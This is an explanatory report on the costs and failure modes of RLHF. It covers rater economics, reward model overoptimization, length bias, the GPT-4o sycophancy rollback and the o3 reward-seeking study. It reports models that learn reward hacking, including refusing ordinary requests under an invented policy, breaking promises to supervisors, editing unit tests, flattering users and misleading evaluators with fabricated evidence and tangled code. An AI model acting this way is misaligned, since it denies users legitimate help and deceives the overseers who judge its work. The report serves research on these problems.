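*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) estimates that a human comparison costs $0.67, based on Google Cloud's rate of about $0.11 per 50 words for human classification work. That estimate excludes the cost of training raters or hiring experts. Lambert writes that in 2026 a human preference label costs around $1 or more, and sometimes over $10 per prompt, compared with less than a cent for a label from a model. Meta's comparisons would have cost $950,000 at $0.67 each and $14.2 million at $10 each.

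The low total is probably an underestimate. The $0.67 is for a summarization task in which annotators read 304 words. Meta's annotators read a short prompt and two answers, about 375 words, which would cost $0.82 at the same rate. If they also read the earlier conversation, each comparison would come to about 775 words and $1.70, or $2.4 million for the whole set. They also had to write the prompts, which a classification rate doesn't cover.

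Lambert initially estimated the cost at $20 million or more. Within days, Interconnects' *Llama 2 follow-up* cut the estimate to about $8 million, or $5.64 per comparison, which falls inside the range. The first estimate was too high because Lambert had counted the price of a whole conversation for each of its roughly four turns. Similarly, if the $10 price covers a conversation with four comparisons, the high total falls to about $3.5 million.

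These sums are large compared with the cost of computing. Sarr (2025), in *The Economics of Alignment*, cites 1,720,320 GPU-hours for pretraining the largest Llama 2 model and uses a rental price of $2.50 per hour, which comes to $4.3 million. The labels cost almost twice that by Lambert's estimate, or less than a quarter at $0.67 each. Sarr's own budget for the labels is lower, at $300,000 to $670,000, partly because Sarr rounds the purchase down to a million comparisons and treats $0.67 as the upper price.

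These totals assume that one person labels each comparison and that the developer uses every label. The table relaxes those assumptions. Its shares for review, waste and expert work are illustrative, and its $50 expert price is the top of the $5–$50 range that Sarr gives without a clear source.

| Arrangement | Total at $0.67 | Total at $10 |
|---|---|---|
| One label per comparison | $0.95 million | $14.2 million |
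| A reviewer repeats one comparison in five | $1.1 million | $17.0 million |
| The developer discards a quarter of the labels and replaces them | $1.3 million | $18.9 million |
| Three people label every comparison | $2.9 million | $42.5 million |
| Experts label one comparison in ten, at $50 each | $7.9 million | $19.9 million |

Expert work takes up the largest share of the bill when ordinary labels are cheap. If an ordinary label costs $0.67, the tenth of comparisons done by experts accounts for about nine tenths of the total.

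Having three raters label each comparison triples the cost and improves accuracy only modestly. If each rater independently picks the better answer 75% of the time, a majority of three picks it 84% of the time. The developer could instead spend the same money on three times as many comparisons with one label each, roughly as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. The cost also depends on local prices. *HRLAIF* (2024) reports paying ¥6.3 per pair for three annotators, a little under a dollar.

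### Getting by with fewer comparisons

A developer can also spend less on labels by choosing more carefully which answers to compare. Usually, a person compares two answers sampled at random from the policy, even if the reward model could already predict which one that person would prefer.

Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, used the policy to generate several answers to each prompt. Their reward model gave each answer a score and an estimate of that score's uncertainty. The software then paired the answer that looked best with either another high-scoring answer or the one for which the reward model's prediction of the winner was least certain. A setting between 0 and 1 controlled the balance between these two options.

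They tested this on a language model with only 70 million parameters. After 1,400 comparisons, the reward model trained on chosen pairs predicted 59.7% of unseen preferences at the best setting, against 56.1% for the one trained on random pairs. After 3,500 comparisons, the figures were 63.5% and 54.9%, so 1,400 chosen pairs did better than 3,500 random ones. However, the test with 3,500 comparisons was a single run, and the model trained on random pairs got worse with more data, which suggests that the figures are noisy.

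Another reward model also replaced the human rater. The reward model being trained may be uncertain about a pair of answers because it hasn't learned enough yet, in which case a label helps, or because the answers are about equally good, in which case people will disagree and a label helps little. A substitute rater that always gives the same label to a pair doesn't reproduce that disagreement, so the two cases look the same.

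Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind report a much larger saving in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*. They used fewer than 20,000 labels to match ordinary RLHF with 200,000. At the prices above, 200,000 labels cost between $134,000 and $2 million, so a tenfold saving is worth having. They also expect a million labels to match a billion with ordinary RLHF, but that extrapolates far beyond the amounts they compared.

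Their method updates the reward model and the policy as raters make their choices, so it suits a company with raters always available better than one that receives a weekly batch of labels from a vendor. Another way to save money is to have people label only the examples a model is likely to get wrong. In *RLTHF* (2025), people supplied about 6% of the labels.

### What the data companies sell now

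The market for human data has grown since Meta bought the Llama 2 labels. ddkang's *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* quotes a Bloomberg report that Scale AI had revenue of about $870 million in 2024 and expected $2 billion in 2025. The $8 million that Lambert gives for the Llama 2 labels is less than 1% of Scale AI's 2024 revenue.

The rest of that revenue is a poor guide to the price of RLHF because it didn't all come from comparisons. Data companies also sell example answers, difficult problems with answers that a program can check, and material for testing models. The argument in ddkang's title is about high-quality human data for post-training in general. The Llama 2 estimates make that argument plausible, but a developer could spend more on human data than on computing and still buy few preference labels.

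Demand has also shifted among these products. Lambert writes that models now produce better example answers than most people can write at scale, except on some of the hardest reasoning problems. It is less clear whether models can replace people for preference labels. Academic studies find that model labels work about as well, but the leading labs still treat their human labels as a competitive advantage. People also write prompts, set difficult tasks and establish the correct answers for tests.

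This last kind of work calls for professionals more than crowd workers. The Shib Daily's *OpenAI Taps Real Freelancer Work to Benchmark AI Office Performance*, drawing on Wired's reporting, describes OpenAI and the data company Handshake AI asking contractors for detailed task requests and the finished work, either the real files or realistic mock-ups. OpenAI can then compare a model's work with the professional's. Expert knowledge also goes into rubrics, which are lists of criteria for scoring an answer. In one of Lambert's examples, a model writes the rubric, but somebody has to supply the reference answer it works from.

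A task of this kind costs much more to produce than a preference label, but it should stay useful for longer. It doesn't depend on one model version's answers, so the developer can reuse it with later versions until it becomes too easy.

### The raters

The Guardian interviewed raters at GlobalLogic, a contractor that works on Google's Gemini. Casilli's *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)* quotes one who described choosing between two answers under guidelines that changed too fast to apply consistently, with no idea what the work was for. Another rater's time limit for each task fell from 30 minutes to 15, according to the excerpts in ArnoldIT's *AI Has a Secret* (2025). Most of a label's cost is the rater's time. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), people were paid £9 an hour, about $12, to mark hate speech in TikTok comments, and each label cost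 $0.083, or about 25 seconds of work. At the same wage, $0.67 buys a little over three minutes, and a 15-minute comparison costs $3 before the vendor's fee. A developer who pays $0.67 for a comparison of long answers is probably paying for hurried reading.

OpenAI still uses human raters on a large scale. Cox (2026) reported in *Inside 'Project Lily'* (404 Media) that hundreds of contractors read real ChatGPT conversations, summarize what the user wants, and then rate and criticize a set of answers. Their instructions include marking down flattery. OpenAI removes usernames and filters out personal details, but acknowledges that some get through. Anthropic told 404 Media that it also uses human review.

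Some of these ratings come from AI. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reports that three contractors on OpenAI projects described rules against using AI, and two of them said people had lost their jobs for breaking them. One contractor admitted using AI and shared what appeared to be a termination letter, which cited the "authenticity" of the work. An internal document mentions projects with more than ten thousand contractors. Mercor, which employed two of the three, said it removes anyone it confirms has used AI to complete a task.

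A developer whose raters consult a chatbot pays human rates for labels that a model would have supplied for less than a cent each, and the labels contain a different kind of error. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data is noisy but has little bias, while data from models is consistent but biased. If many raters consult the same chatbot, they will tend to make the same mistakes, so asking three raters instead of one will not remove them.

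Catching raters who use AI takes more human work. OpenAI's contractors include reviewers who look for repetitive wording, certain punctuation and suspiciously fast completion. They are told not to use AI detection tools, because these are unreliable, and not to explain their suspicions to the rater, who could then hide the signs. The signs help reviewers check written critiques, but when a rater only chooses between two answers, there is no wording to inspect.

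A fourth contractor, who had worked for several AI companies, told Cox about choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst. If honest raters pick the better answer 90% of the time and a tenth of all labels are random, the share of correct labels falls to 86%. If that tenth instead comes from people who reverse their honest choice, it falls to 82%. Reviewers would have trouble spotting either practice because honest raters often disagree. When three people rated the helpfulness of Llama 2's answers, their agreement scored only 0.37 to 0.55 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

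## What happens when a model is trained too hard against a reward model

A reward model can score answers wrongly even if all its training labels were correct, because it is trained on a limited number of answers and has to extrapolate to the rest. Reinforcement learning then steers the policy towards answers the reward model scores too highly. The policy improves at first, but if training continues, its answers get worse, which is called overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured when the decline begins.

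### A stand-in for human judges

Measuring overoptimization with people would have taken a very large number of judgments, so Gao and colleagues used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model in their place and called it the gold model. It labeled the answer it scored higher in each pair as the better one, so the labels contained no careless or random choices. The researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimized a policy against a proxy and used the gold model only to check the results.

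They did this with PPO, in most runs without a KL penalty, and with best-of-$n$ sampling, which leaves the policy unchanged. In best-of-$n$ sampling, the policy generates $n$ answers to a prompt, and the software keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

One of the prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a 12-million-parameter proxy, the highest-scoring of 10 answers was "A sponge". The highest-scoring of 100 was a sentence about a tornado being a swirling cloud of swirling air. The proxy scored the tornado answer above the sponge (0.90 against 0.23), but the gold model scored it below (−0.34 against 0.48). The proxy's top answer out of 30,000 described a pothole, and its gold score was slightly higher than the sponge's, so results for single questions are irregular, and the gold model also scores some answers oddly. Averaged over many questions, the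 proxy score kept rising with more optimization, while the gold score rose and then fell.

### Two curves and their peaks

To compare runs, Gao and colleagues measured how far the optimized policy $\pi$ had moved from the initial one. They used the square root of the KL divergence:

$$d = \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{init}})}.$$

For best-of-$n$ sampling, the KL divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is about 1.4 for 10 samples and 5.9 for 1,000. The gold score $R$ closely followed one curve for each method:

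$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

A score of 0 is the initial policy's average, and the unit is one standard deviation of the gold scores. Roughly, $\alpha$ sets how quickly the answers improve at first, and $\beta$ sets how strongly overoptimization counteracts the improvement. Both depend on the reward model and differ between the two methods.

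The gold score peaks where the slope of its curve is zero, which means $\alpha - 2\beta d = 0$ for best-of-$n$ and $\alpha - \beta\log d - \beta = 0$ for reinforcement learning. Solving each equation for $d$ and substituting the result into its curve gives the following.

| | Best of $n$ | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance at the peak | $\alpha/2\beta$ | $e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ |
| Gold score at the peak | $\alpha^2/4\beta$ | $\beta e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ |
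| Distance at which the whole gain is lost | $\alpha/\beta$ | $e^{\alpha/\beta}$ |

Suppose that $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$ for best-of-$n$ sampling. The gold score peaks at 1 when $d = 2$, a KL divergence of 4. Reaching this peak takes about 147 samples per prompt. With 22,000 samples, about 150 times as many, $d$ is 3 and the gold score falls to 0.75. For reinforcement learning, suppose that $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.2$. The gold score then peaks at 0.90 when $d$ is about 4.5, and falls to 0.67 by the time $d$ reaches 8.

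Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right at the very start of training, because its slope there is infinite.

Distance from the starting policy is a poor basis for comparing the two methods. PPO moved the policy much further than best-of-$n$ did for the same improvement, since a policy can change in many ways that don't affect its reward. At equal proxy scores, the methods looked more alike, and PPO reached the higher peak gold score.

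### What moved the peak

Larger reward models allowed more optimization before the gold score fell. In the reinforcement learning runs, a single value of $\alpha$ fitted reward models of every size, while $\beta$ fell steadily as they grew. A small change in $\beta$ matters a lot because the formula for the peak's position has $\beta$ in an exponent. In the example above, reducing $\beta$ from 0.2 to 0.18 moves the peak from a distance of 4.5 to 5.9 and raises it from 0.90 to 1.07. A larger policy didn't move the peak much. A policy with 6 billion parameters started out better than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from the training, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

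More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, reward models of every size predicted the gold model's choices little better than chance. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times made no difference to the gold score, while training on 8,000 different comparisons improved it substantially.

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of data, but Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and varied the number of comparisons, $M$, from 600 to 300,000. The peak gold score grew very slowly, in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$. By that formula, going from 600 comparisons to 6,000 improves the peak by about a quarter more than going from 30,000 to 300,000. At $0.67 per human comparison, the first increase costs about $3,600 and the second about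 $181,000.

For their smallest reward model, $\log M$ fitted almost as well as $\sqrt{\log M}$, so the exact formula is less certain than the diminishing returns. Their theory also implies that the KL divergence a developer allows should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so collecting ten times as many comparisons justifies only a fixed amount of extra optimization. They tested best-of-$n$ sampling and an idealized version of reinforcement learning, but have not used human labels or trained a policy.

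In Gao and colleagues' runs, the KL penalty raised the proxy score at any given distance from the starting policy but did not measurably improve the gold score, which depended only on that distance. The penalty also made the policy settle at a shorter distance, much as stopping the training early would have done. This fits OpenAI's finding that people liked InstructGPT best with a moderate penalty, which may simply have stopped the policy at about the right distance. Gao and colleagues warn, though, that the result could be sensitive to their training settings.

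### Answer length

Gao and colleagues think the gold score falls mainly because of answers unlike any the reward model was trained on. In their example, longer answers are better throughout the training data, so the reward model may learn that longer is always better, and the policy can then produce answers far longer than any in that data. Random error in the reward model can't explain the fall. If the proxy score were the true score plus independent, normally distributed noise, optimization would partly favor answers whose noise happened to be high, but the gold score would keep rising. If the noise had half the variance of the true score, for example, a third of the apparent gain would be false.

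In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of RLHF's improvement in reward came from longer answers. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with PPO on three sets of preferences. On WebGPT, a set of human comparisons of long answers to questions, the average answer grew from 100 tokens to 230. When the researchers compared rewards among answers of similar length, only 2% of the gain remained on WebGPT, and 27% and 53% remained on the other two datasets.

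They also replaced the reward model with a formula that depended only on length and was highest at 156 tokens. On WebGPT, the resulting policy beat the SFT model in 56% of comparisons, against 58% for PPO with the learned reward model. Language models judged these comparisons, and they may favour long answers. Such a bias can't fully explain the result, because picking the longest of eight SFT answers won only 48% of the time, even though those answers were longer than the length-trained policy's. When the researchers removed the KL penalty from the length-only training, the answers got longer still and the win rate fell to 53%. They suspect that the penalty had discouraged repetitive padding and pushed the policy towards more descriptive answers.

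The obvious remedies for excess length had side effects. Tripling the KL penalty in ordinary PPO shortened WebGPT answers to 120 tokens, but judges preferred them to the standard PPO answers only 45% of the time. When the training comparisons were balanced so that long answers won no more often than short ones, the reward model lost its preference for length, but its accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to guessing.

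Some preference for length is probably correct. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) notes that people often want more detail and sometimes ask for it, so a reward model that ignores length may also be wrong. Developers have since overcorrected some reward models. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) gave five reward models pairs of answers to school mathematics problems, one wrong and one correct, with the correct answer either concise or padded to about 480 words. The length of the correct answer affected the accuracy of all five. The oldest did much better when the correct answer was padded. Several of the newer ones did worse, and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

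Fein and colleagues reduced this error by finding the direction in the reward model's internal activations that corresponds to length and removing it. This takes little labeled data and no retraining, and it barely affected overall accuracy. It also worked on the reward models' bias against answers that express uncertainty. It did not work well on flattery or on bias toward a particular model's writing style, which don't correspond to a single direction. A developer can therefore repair some known flaws this way, but the policy may learn to exploit others before the developer finds them.

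### Fresh labels, ensembles and reasoning judges

Collecting new labels on the policy's latest answers, as Meta did for Llama 2, addresses the cause more directly, because the reward model is then trained on answers like the ones it has to score. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) simulated four rounds of this with a gold model and a policy of 410 million parameters. In the first round, the gold score dropped below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200, but by the fourth round it stayed positive even at high divergences. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth.

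Training each new reward model on the labels from all rounds worked best. Restarting the policy from the SFT model each round also helped. When the researchers instead continued from the previous round's policy, it did not recover from earlier overoptimization, and its average gold score in the last two rounds never rose above zero. A developer who relabels therefore has to pay for the computing to repeat the reinforcement learning as well as for the labels.

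Training several reward models and combining their scores needs no new labels. An answer then gets an inflated score only if all or most of the models overrate it. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reviews earlier experiments and reports that cautious ways of combining scores can reduce overoptimization substantially, especially when the labels are noisy. Ensembles work better when each model comes from a separate pretraining run, but even those models share some flaws.

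*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows mathematically that if the errors of the reward models in an ensemble average out to zero, the loss from imperfect rewards shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ models, so halving it takes four times as many. If the models share a bias, adding more brings the policy closer to the one that is best according to the biased reward. Reward models often start from the same base model and learn from the same labels, so shared bias is likely. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), using several models as judges gave a smoother reward than using one, but the policy still eventually earned more reward while solving fewer mathematics problems. Wolf and colleagues found that averaging reward models from different rounds added little when the models had 70 million parameters and more when they had 160 million.

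A more recent idea is the generative reward model, which writes out its reasoning before giving a score. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared such judges with ones that give a score straight away, using gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, as the gold judge. Every policy trained against a judge without reasoning ended in severe reward hacking. Larger judges delayed the hacking, and a KL penalty didn't prevent it.

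Policies trained against the reasoning judges also earned high scores from the gold judge. But when the researchers read the answers, they found that a Llama model with 8 billion parameters had learned to refuse ordinary requests, invent a platform policy that forbade them, and add a note praising its own refusal. When asked for 350 words on good habits, it said that policy didn't allow it to write text. All of the about 100 answers the researchers checked used this strategy. The strategy also worked on GPT-4.1, the judge in a public benchmark, where the model beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time at creative writing.

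This result also exposes a weakness in the gold-model method, which can detect overoptimization only while the gold model's own scores are reliable. Gao and colleagues warned in 2022 that their curves might no longer hold once policies could manipulate the reward model, which they thought their own policies were too weak to do. Testing the judges on a fixed set of answers wouldn't have revealed the problem either. The 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning scored 87.8 for agreement with the gold judge, and the 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored 89.3, yet training against them produced very different policies. Reasoning judges also need a lot of compute. Liu, Yu and colleagues used 32 GPUs to train each policy and another 32 to run the judge, for about 120 hours.

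### Pleasing the grader in o3

DeepSeek avoided learned reward models when training R1 to reason, partly because of reward hacking, but a policy can also learn to seek high scores from other kinds of grader. Researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, looked for this in OpenAI's reasoning model o3 (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*). They took four versions of the model from successive points in one reinforcement learning run, which was meant to improve its capabilities and included no safety training.

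A model that does what its developers intend behaves the same as one that does whatever its grader rewards, as long as the grader rewards the right things. To tell the two apart, the researchers changed what the model believed about the grader. They trained one copy on thousands of invented articles and memos in which the grader rewarded finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. They trained a second copy on documents with these two preferences swapped. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, on a task it would fail if it kept the promise.

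| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version had already broken its promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any invented documents. The belief that the grader rewarded honesty changed its behaviour. The pattern was similar in a test where the model could falsify a report.

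The researchers also tested harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership or even EU law. The results changed comparatively little over the run when the documents set two of these non-grader sources against each other, so later versions weren't simply better at absorbing documents. The increase was clear on two of the four main tests, but results were mixed on the other two. These findings come from a single run and mostly from short programming tasks.

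The run combined RLHF with other rewards, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of human preferences. Højmark and colleagues suspect that the main cause was outcome-based reinforcement learning, which rewards the final result. Their invented documents described an automatic grader for code. The study shows that during a real reinforcement learning run, a model can become more responsive to what it believes its grader rewards. A reward model trained on human preferences is also a grader, so RLHF alone could plausibly have the same effect, but the study doesn't show that it does or how large the effect would be. Testing this would require the same measurements on a run in which such a reward model supplied the only reward.

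Dropping RLHF would not necessarily prevent the problem either. Højmark and colleagues tested two models that Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had trained on coding tasks. Unit tests were the only reward, with no human preference labels or learned reward model, and both models had learned to cheat by editing the tests. After this training, changing a model's beliefs about the grader shifted its coding style by an average of 86 percentage points in a version of gpt-oss-120b, up from 33 before, and by 15 points in a version of the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, up from 2.

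## The GPT-4o rollback of April 2025 and the limits of human judgment

On Thursday 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model most people used in ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. By the following Monday OpenAI was withdrawing the update. According to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this sycophancy, which means telling people what they want to hear, whether or not it is accurate or good for them.

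The overoptimized policies in Gao and colleagues' experiments exploited a reward model's mistakes. The GPT-4o update poses a harder problem for RLHF because the people who tried it seemed to like it.

### An update that passed its tests

OpenAI had changed several things at once, including how the model used feedback, memory and recent data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. Training already combined many rewards, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI also saw cases in which memory made the sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. It did not report an experiment that separated the changes, so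 its explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

In an earlier, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the problem on focusing too much on short-term feedback. A thumbs-up records how someone felt on reading an answer, before they could know whether they would later regret taking the advice.

OpenAI's usual checks before launch gave mixed results. The model generally did well on offline evaluations, which run it on fixed sets of prompts, but none of the evaluations OpenAI used to approve a launch tracked sycophancy. The safety evaluations that could block a launch mostly tested for direct harm by malicious users. The small number of users who got the new model in an A/B test seemed to like it. The only warning came from some of the expert testers who spend time talking to each new model, who said its behaviour felt slightly off. Nobody had asked the testers to look for sycophancy,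 and some were more worried about a change in tone.

OpenAI trusted the users' reactions over the testers' impressions, and later said this was the wrong decision. The A/B test was also weaker evidence than it seemed, because such tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, and OpenAI had just trained the model to get better ratings. If the model had learned to do this through flattery, the flattery would also have improved its test results.

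By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. This reduced much of the harm. The full rollback began on Monday and took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its launch process. It promised to block launches over problems with deception or personality even when A/B tests look good, to consider an opt-in trial before some releases, and to announce even subtle updates. It also said it would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. It did not promise to stop training on thumbs-up ratings, which it still described as often useful. Most of these measures take staff time and delay releases, which can add to the expense of using ratings that are almost free to collect.

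### Raters, reward model or policy

Casper and colleagues sort the problems of RLHF by where they arise, which is useful because a remedy for one kind of problem may not fix another.

| Source of the fault | What goes wrong | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | People approve of bad answers, or can't tell that they are bad | Different raters, better instructions, help with checking |
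| Reward model | Its scores don't match people's judgments, or one score can't represent people who disagree | Fresh labels, larger or multiple reward models, separate scores |
| Policy | It behaves well in situations like those in training and badly elsewhere | More varied training prompts |

If people sometimes prefer agreement to accuracy, even a perfect reward model will learn that preference. Suppose two answers are equally good except that one endorses the user's mistake, and people choose that one 55% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the endorsing answer's score should be 0.20 higher, because $\sigma(0.20)$ is about 0.55.

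Reinforcement learning can then turn this slight preference into a strong habit. For a reward $r$ and a KL penalty with coefficient $\beta$, the policy that maximizes the objective is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model. With $\beta = 0.1$, a score difference of 0.20 multiplies the odds of endorsing the mistake by $e^2$, or about 7.4. A model that used to endorse it 10% of the time would then do so 45% of the time. With InstructGPT's $\beta$ of 0.02, the odds would rise about 22,000-fold, and the model would almost always agree. Real training stops well short of this ideal policy, and answers differ in many other ways that also affect their scores, but the pressure is in the same direction.

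In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove more generally that, when optimization is weak, training makes a model agree with false beliefs more often if its agreeing answers score higher on average than its correcting ones. The effect is largest when the model starts out undecided between agreeing and correcting, and it disappears if the model never endorsed the mistake before training.

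How strongly people prefer an answer matters as well as how often they choose it. For example, an agreeing answer might beat each of nine dull corrections 60% of the time but lose to an excellent tenth one 99% of the time. It would win 54% of all comparisons, yet its score would be lower than the corrections' average. A few very good corrections in the data can therefore outweigh many mild preferences for agreement.

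### What people's choices reward

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found sycophancy in five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user responded to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user suggested a wrong answer, the assistants' accuracy fell by up to 27%.

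To see whether human labels encourage this, the researchers took 15,000 preference pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data and had GPT-4 compare the answers on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or more assertive. They then predicted people's choices from those features. The predictions were right for 71% of new pairs, about the same as a 52-billion-parameter reward model's. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. But neither it nor any other single feature changed an answer's chances of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, and people also favoured truthful answers.

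Next they tested the reward model used to train Claude 2 on 266 misconceptions. It scored a persuasive answer endorsing the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. This may partly reflect a preference for detail, since the bare correction explained nothing. When the correction explained the mistake, it usually scored higher than the endorsement, but for the hardest misconceptions the endorsement still won 45% of the time. These endorsements were unusually persuasive because the researchers had picked each one as the best of 4,096 attempts. Crowd workers without internet access also tended to prefer the explained corrections, but less reliably for harder misconceptions.

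Optimizing against this reward model had mixed effects. During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 became more likely to tailor its feedback to the user's tastes and to repeat the user's mistakes. But using the reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from another model made repeated mistakes less likely. Claude 2 was already sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so earlier training must have contributed.

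Shapira and colleagues help explain the mixed results. They had public reward models score 64 answers that went along with a user's false belief and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. On those prompts, picking the highest-scoring of $n$ answers produced more agreement as $n$ grew, while on the others it produced less. The experiment measured the reward models, not the people who labeled their training data, so some of the bias may come from errors in fitting the labels.

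They also suspect, but haven't tested, that the bias is worst when the person who wrote the prompt judges the answer, because someone with a misconception will tend to prefer an answer that repeats it. If they are right, thumbs-up ratings are especially risky, since they all come from the person who wrote the prompt.

Researchers at Meta think raters have been blamed too much for sycophancy. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, point out that agreeing with a user who is right is not sycophancy. They graded the answers in three sets of human comparisons by how far each answer validated the user's claims. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often raters chose the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one.

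| Dataset and raters | All comparisons | Correct factual claims | Wrong claims about morals or relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data (crowd workers) | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena (visitors to a public website) | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment (annotators in five countries) | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

In all three, the two answers were most often equally agreeable. Much of the remaining preference for agreement was justified, but Chatbot Arena's visitors strongly favoured validation on moral and personal questions where the user was wrong. Community Alignment's annotators slightly favoured correction. Even a weak preference can matter once training amplifies it. A model rewarded for agreeing with correct claims may also learn to agree in general.

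These differences partly support one reply to critics of RLHF, that developers should choose raters more carefully and give them better instructions. The support is limited because the three datasets also contain different questions and answers. Instructions can also have side effects. OpenAI's researchers suspected that InstructGPT became too cautious because they had told labelers to reward humility. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also suggest checking how the data treats correct and incorrect claims before training, and rebalancing it where answers that correct a mistake lose too often.

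Other remedies do not change the labels. When Sharma and colleagues placed a request for truthful answers before each conversation that the Claude 2 reward model scored, it selected less sycophantic answers. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever the policy endorses a false belief. They prove that this is the smallest correction that stops training from increasing sycophancy. In the 55% example, a penalty of 0.20 would be just enough. They did not train a model with the penalty, however. The method also needs a reliable way to detect agreement, and the policy may learn to agree in ways the detector misses.

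Replacing human raters with a model doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model against an automated judge whose grading criteria emphasized values such as supportiveness and empathy. The trained model agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than one trained with criteria that played those values down. The researchers had searched for values likely to have this effect, and values picked at random sometimes increased inappropriate agreement and sometimes reduced it.

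Some sycophancy arises after training. Across 14 models, placing a profile of the user just before the question increased inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. This fits OpenAI's suspicion that ChatGPT's memory can contribute to sycophancy. Better preference labels would not necessarily prevent this effect.

### Convincing people who can't check

Sycophancy appeals to a rater's wish to be agreed with. A policy could also learn to sound right to raters who don't have time to check its answers. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this on two tasks in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024).

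In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The researchers trained one policy with a reward model for judging such arguments and another with a general reward model based on Chatbot Arena votes. They hired 35 evaluators through Upwork and gave them three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the programming task, the model was rewarded for passing the two easiest tests, a rule the researchers chose to imitate how people check code. Ten students had ten minutes to judge whether a program worked, and they could write and run their own tests. Each group judged answers to 250 questions from models before and after PPO.

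| Task and reward | Change in approval (percentage points) | Wrong answers approved before PPO | Wrong answers approved after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Real accuracy barely changed. With the general reward model, it went from about 52% to about 50%, the score expected from guessing. The evaluators kept up their effort, using their full three minutes on the reading task and spending slightly longer on programs written after PPO. The trained reading models invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that was hard to read but passed the few tests people thought to run. One of its programs passed every test the evaluator wrote but only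 27% of the official tests, compared with 58% for the program written before PPO.

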